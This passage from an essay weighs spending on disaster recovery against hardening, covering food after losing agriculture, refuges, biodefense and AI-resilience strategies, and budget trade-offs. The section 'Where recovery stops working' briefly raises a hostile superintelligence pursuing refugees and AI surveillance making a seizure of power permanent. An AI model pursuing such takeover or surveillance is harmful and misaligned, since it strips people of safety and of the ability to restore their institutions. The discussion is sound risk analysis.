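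*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) considers an even worse case, in which every crop dies and none will grow again. Rationed stocks would last the United States 21 or 22 months if this happened in September, just before the main harvest, and almost 70 months if it happened in December. In that time the country would have to build factories for gas-fed bacteria. These could feed everyone for about $530 billion, using 16 percent of the country's natural gas and 6 percent of its electricity, though people would also need supplements because the bacteria don't provide complete nutrition. A loss in September would leave little room for error, and Richards recommends designing and testing the factories in advance.

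Both studies assume that industry survives. Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025), in *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry*, examine how much food farmers could grow with draft animals and no fertilizer or machines. By the fourth year of a nuclear winter, these farmers could feed over half the world's population. Billions of people might die before then, but humanity could eventually rebuild.

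### Refuges

A refuge protects people and skills so that survivors can rebuild elsewhere. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, American Samoa turned ships away and recorded no deaths from the disease, while neighboring Western Samoa let in an infected ship and lost about a fifth of its population.

American Samoa closed its harbors because news of the pandemic arrived before the virus. A pathogen that spread silently for months would arrive before any warning. Protection against it would require a refuge where people already live in isolation and newcomers wait in quarantine for longer than the pathogen can stay hidden.

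Islands can also be refuges from famine. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looks for crops that could feed New Zealand through a nuclear winter, and suggests studying whether the country could also feed refugees. The settlements on other planets that Buterin discusses would be the most isolated refuges, but none exists. He expects the techniques for living there to be useful on Earth even if the settlements never work.

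A program concerned with final harms should still fund recovery, mainly because food and refuges lower the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

### Harvard's deterrence by resilience and RAND's endurance race

Two strategies from the summer of 2026 give recovery a larger role than d/acc does. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues at Harvard combine prevention, detection, attribution, readiness, response and resilience against biological threats. They include recovery because they put the chance of preventing every threat at "essentially zero". They want biotechnology companies to promise laboratories and factories for emergencies, much as American airlines promise planes to the military. They also propose emergency teams that would fly to outbreaks, and more drug manufacturing within the United States to reduce dependence on China.

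Sherwood-Randall and colleagues expect attackers to lose interest if a country can limit the damage and recover quickly. This deterrent would work best against a government that wants to paralyze a rival for months, and less well against terrorists who mainly want to kill people, because recovery cannot undo deaths. They acknowledge that no law gives the plan's emergency teams a clear chain of command and that no budget would keep the teams ready between emergencies.

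In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, RAND researcher Jackson (2026) argues on economic grounds that a country that starts later in the race to build advanced AI may eventually gain more than the winner if it better handles the accidents and misuse that follow. Jackson illustrates this with a runner-up whose costs are 5 percent lower.

The result depends heavily on how much the accidents cost. Suppose AI brings each country $100 billion a year in benefits, the winner's accidents cost $95 billion, and the runner-up's cost 5 percent less, or $90.25 billion. The winner nets $5 billion a year and the runner-up $9.75 billion, so a runner-up that starts five years late catches up after just over ten years. If the winner's accidents cost only $20 billion, the same 5 percent advantage is worth $1 billion a year, and catching up takes about 400 years. Jackson accepts that resilience is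 less important when AI causes little damage.

Jackson advises keeping ways to work without AI. Like Lohn, Jackson wants operators to be able to return to manual control, as the crews on Plum Island needed to do when they stopped trusting their computers. Jackson also advises people who let an AI agent manage their money to keep an account that the agent can't reach. Such fallbacks cost money every year and look wasteful until something fails.

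The Harvard plan relies on national institutions, while d/acc favors tools that a town or hospital can use without waiting for the government. The two could complement each other, since a town needs its own tools when a national reserve can't reach it, but still needs the reserve for equipment it can't make, such as transformers. Jackson deliberately sets extinction aside, so the paper's case for resilience applies to the many disasters that countries survive. Jackson also writes that the paper is not an argument against prevention.

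### Where recovery stops working

No recovery plan works after extinction, and refuges may not prevent extinction if an attacker pursues the people inside. Buterin doubts that even Mars would be safe from a hostile superintelligence.

A permanent seizure of power could make recovery impossible even if everyone survived. Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away", to explain why past tyrannies had limits. Opponents could usually hide and regroup somewhere distant. If AI surveillance reached everywhere, backups and food stores would keep people alive, but the survivors would have no way to restore their institutions.

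Recovery can also fail if the attacker does not stop, and it depends more on hardening the longer the attacks can continue. Suppose a country has to restore 100 substations and repairs ten a day. Without further attacks, it finishes in ten days. If an attacker disables eight restored substations each day, the work takes about 50 days, and if the attacker disables ten, it never ends. Sending more crews helps, and so does hardening each substation before reconnecting it.

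Some biological agents also remain dangerous long after their release. Britain tested anthrax on Gruinard, a small Scottish island, during the Second World War. The spores survived in the soil for more than four decades, until workers soaked the ground with formaldehyde. The government declared the island safe in 1990. Nobody could decontaminate a continent this way. Mirror bacteria might be worse because they could multiply in the soil, so people leaving a refuge after ten years might face greater danger than when they entered.

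### Dividing a fixed budget

There is no established formula for dividing money between hardening and recovery, but a simple model shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a government has $10 billion. Spending *x* billion on hardening divides the chance that an attack succeeds by 1 + *x*, and spending *y* billion on recovery divides the lasting damage by 1 + *y*. Each additional billion then helps less than the one before. The table gives the expected loss that remains, as a share of the loss with no spending:

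| Hardening | Recovery | Final harm | Recoverable disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 billion | 100% | 9% |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | 17% | 3% |
| $8 billion | $2 billion | 11% | 4% |
| $10 billion | $0 | 9% | 9% |

Moving the last $2 billion from hardening to recovery raises the risk of the final harm by about a fifth, but cuts the remaining loss from recoverable disasters by more than half. In this model, the move is worthwhile if the expected loss from recoverable disasters was originally at least three-eighths of the expected loss from final ones. Someone who counts all future generations among the victims of extinction would probably leave the money in hardening.

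Real budgets should still include some recovery measures, because the first steps are often very cheap. Rivers and colleagues assume that $30 million to $300 million of technical preparation and planning would be enough to expand resilient foods reasonably successfully. That is at most 3 percent of the $10 billion in the example, and it might save billions of lives.

A sensible government would pay early for recovery plans, offline copies, drills and essential stocks, and spend most of the remaining money on hardening, because air cleaners and secure chips must be installed before an attack to be of any use. But the United States can wait until after a disaster to build $530 billion worth of food factories, as long as it has tested designs and enough stored food to last until they are running.

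### Whether faith in recovery weakens prevention

People who expect to recover from a disaster may try less hard to prevent it. In the early 1980s, for example, a Pentagon official claimed most Americans could survive a nuclear war if they dug holes and covered them with doors and earth. Critics feared such confidence would make leaders more willing to risk a war.

Direct evidence on catastrophic risks is scarce. The closest comparison may be climate policy, where some people feared that talking about adaptation would reduce support for cutting emissions. Amanda Carrico and colleagues tested this in a 2015 experiment and found little sign of such an effect. Reading about sea walls and heat plans may even make a danger seem more real. But the participants were members of the public, and a finance minister looking for savings might react differently.

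Hardening can cause complacency too. Levees encourage people to build on land that used to flood, so a flood that breaches them destroys more houses. A country with clean air in its offices might likewise let its vaccine factories close.

A more definite danger is that governments will fund recovery at the expense of hardening. Healy and Malhotra found that American voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness. Recovery therefore attracts money after every disaster, while hardening has to compete for funds in quiet years. Refusing to prepare for recovery would not correct this, because governments would still pay for relief and would probably do it badly. A separate multiyear budget for hardening would at least keep relief costs from consuming the money meant for prevention.
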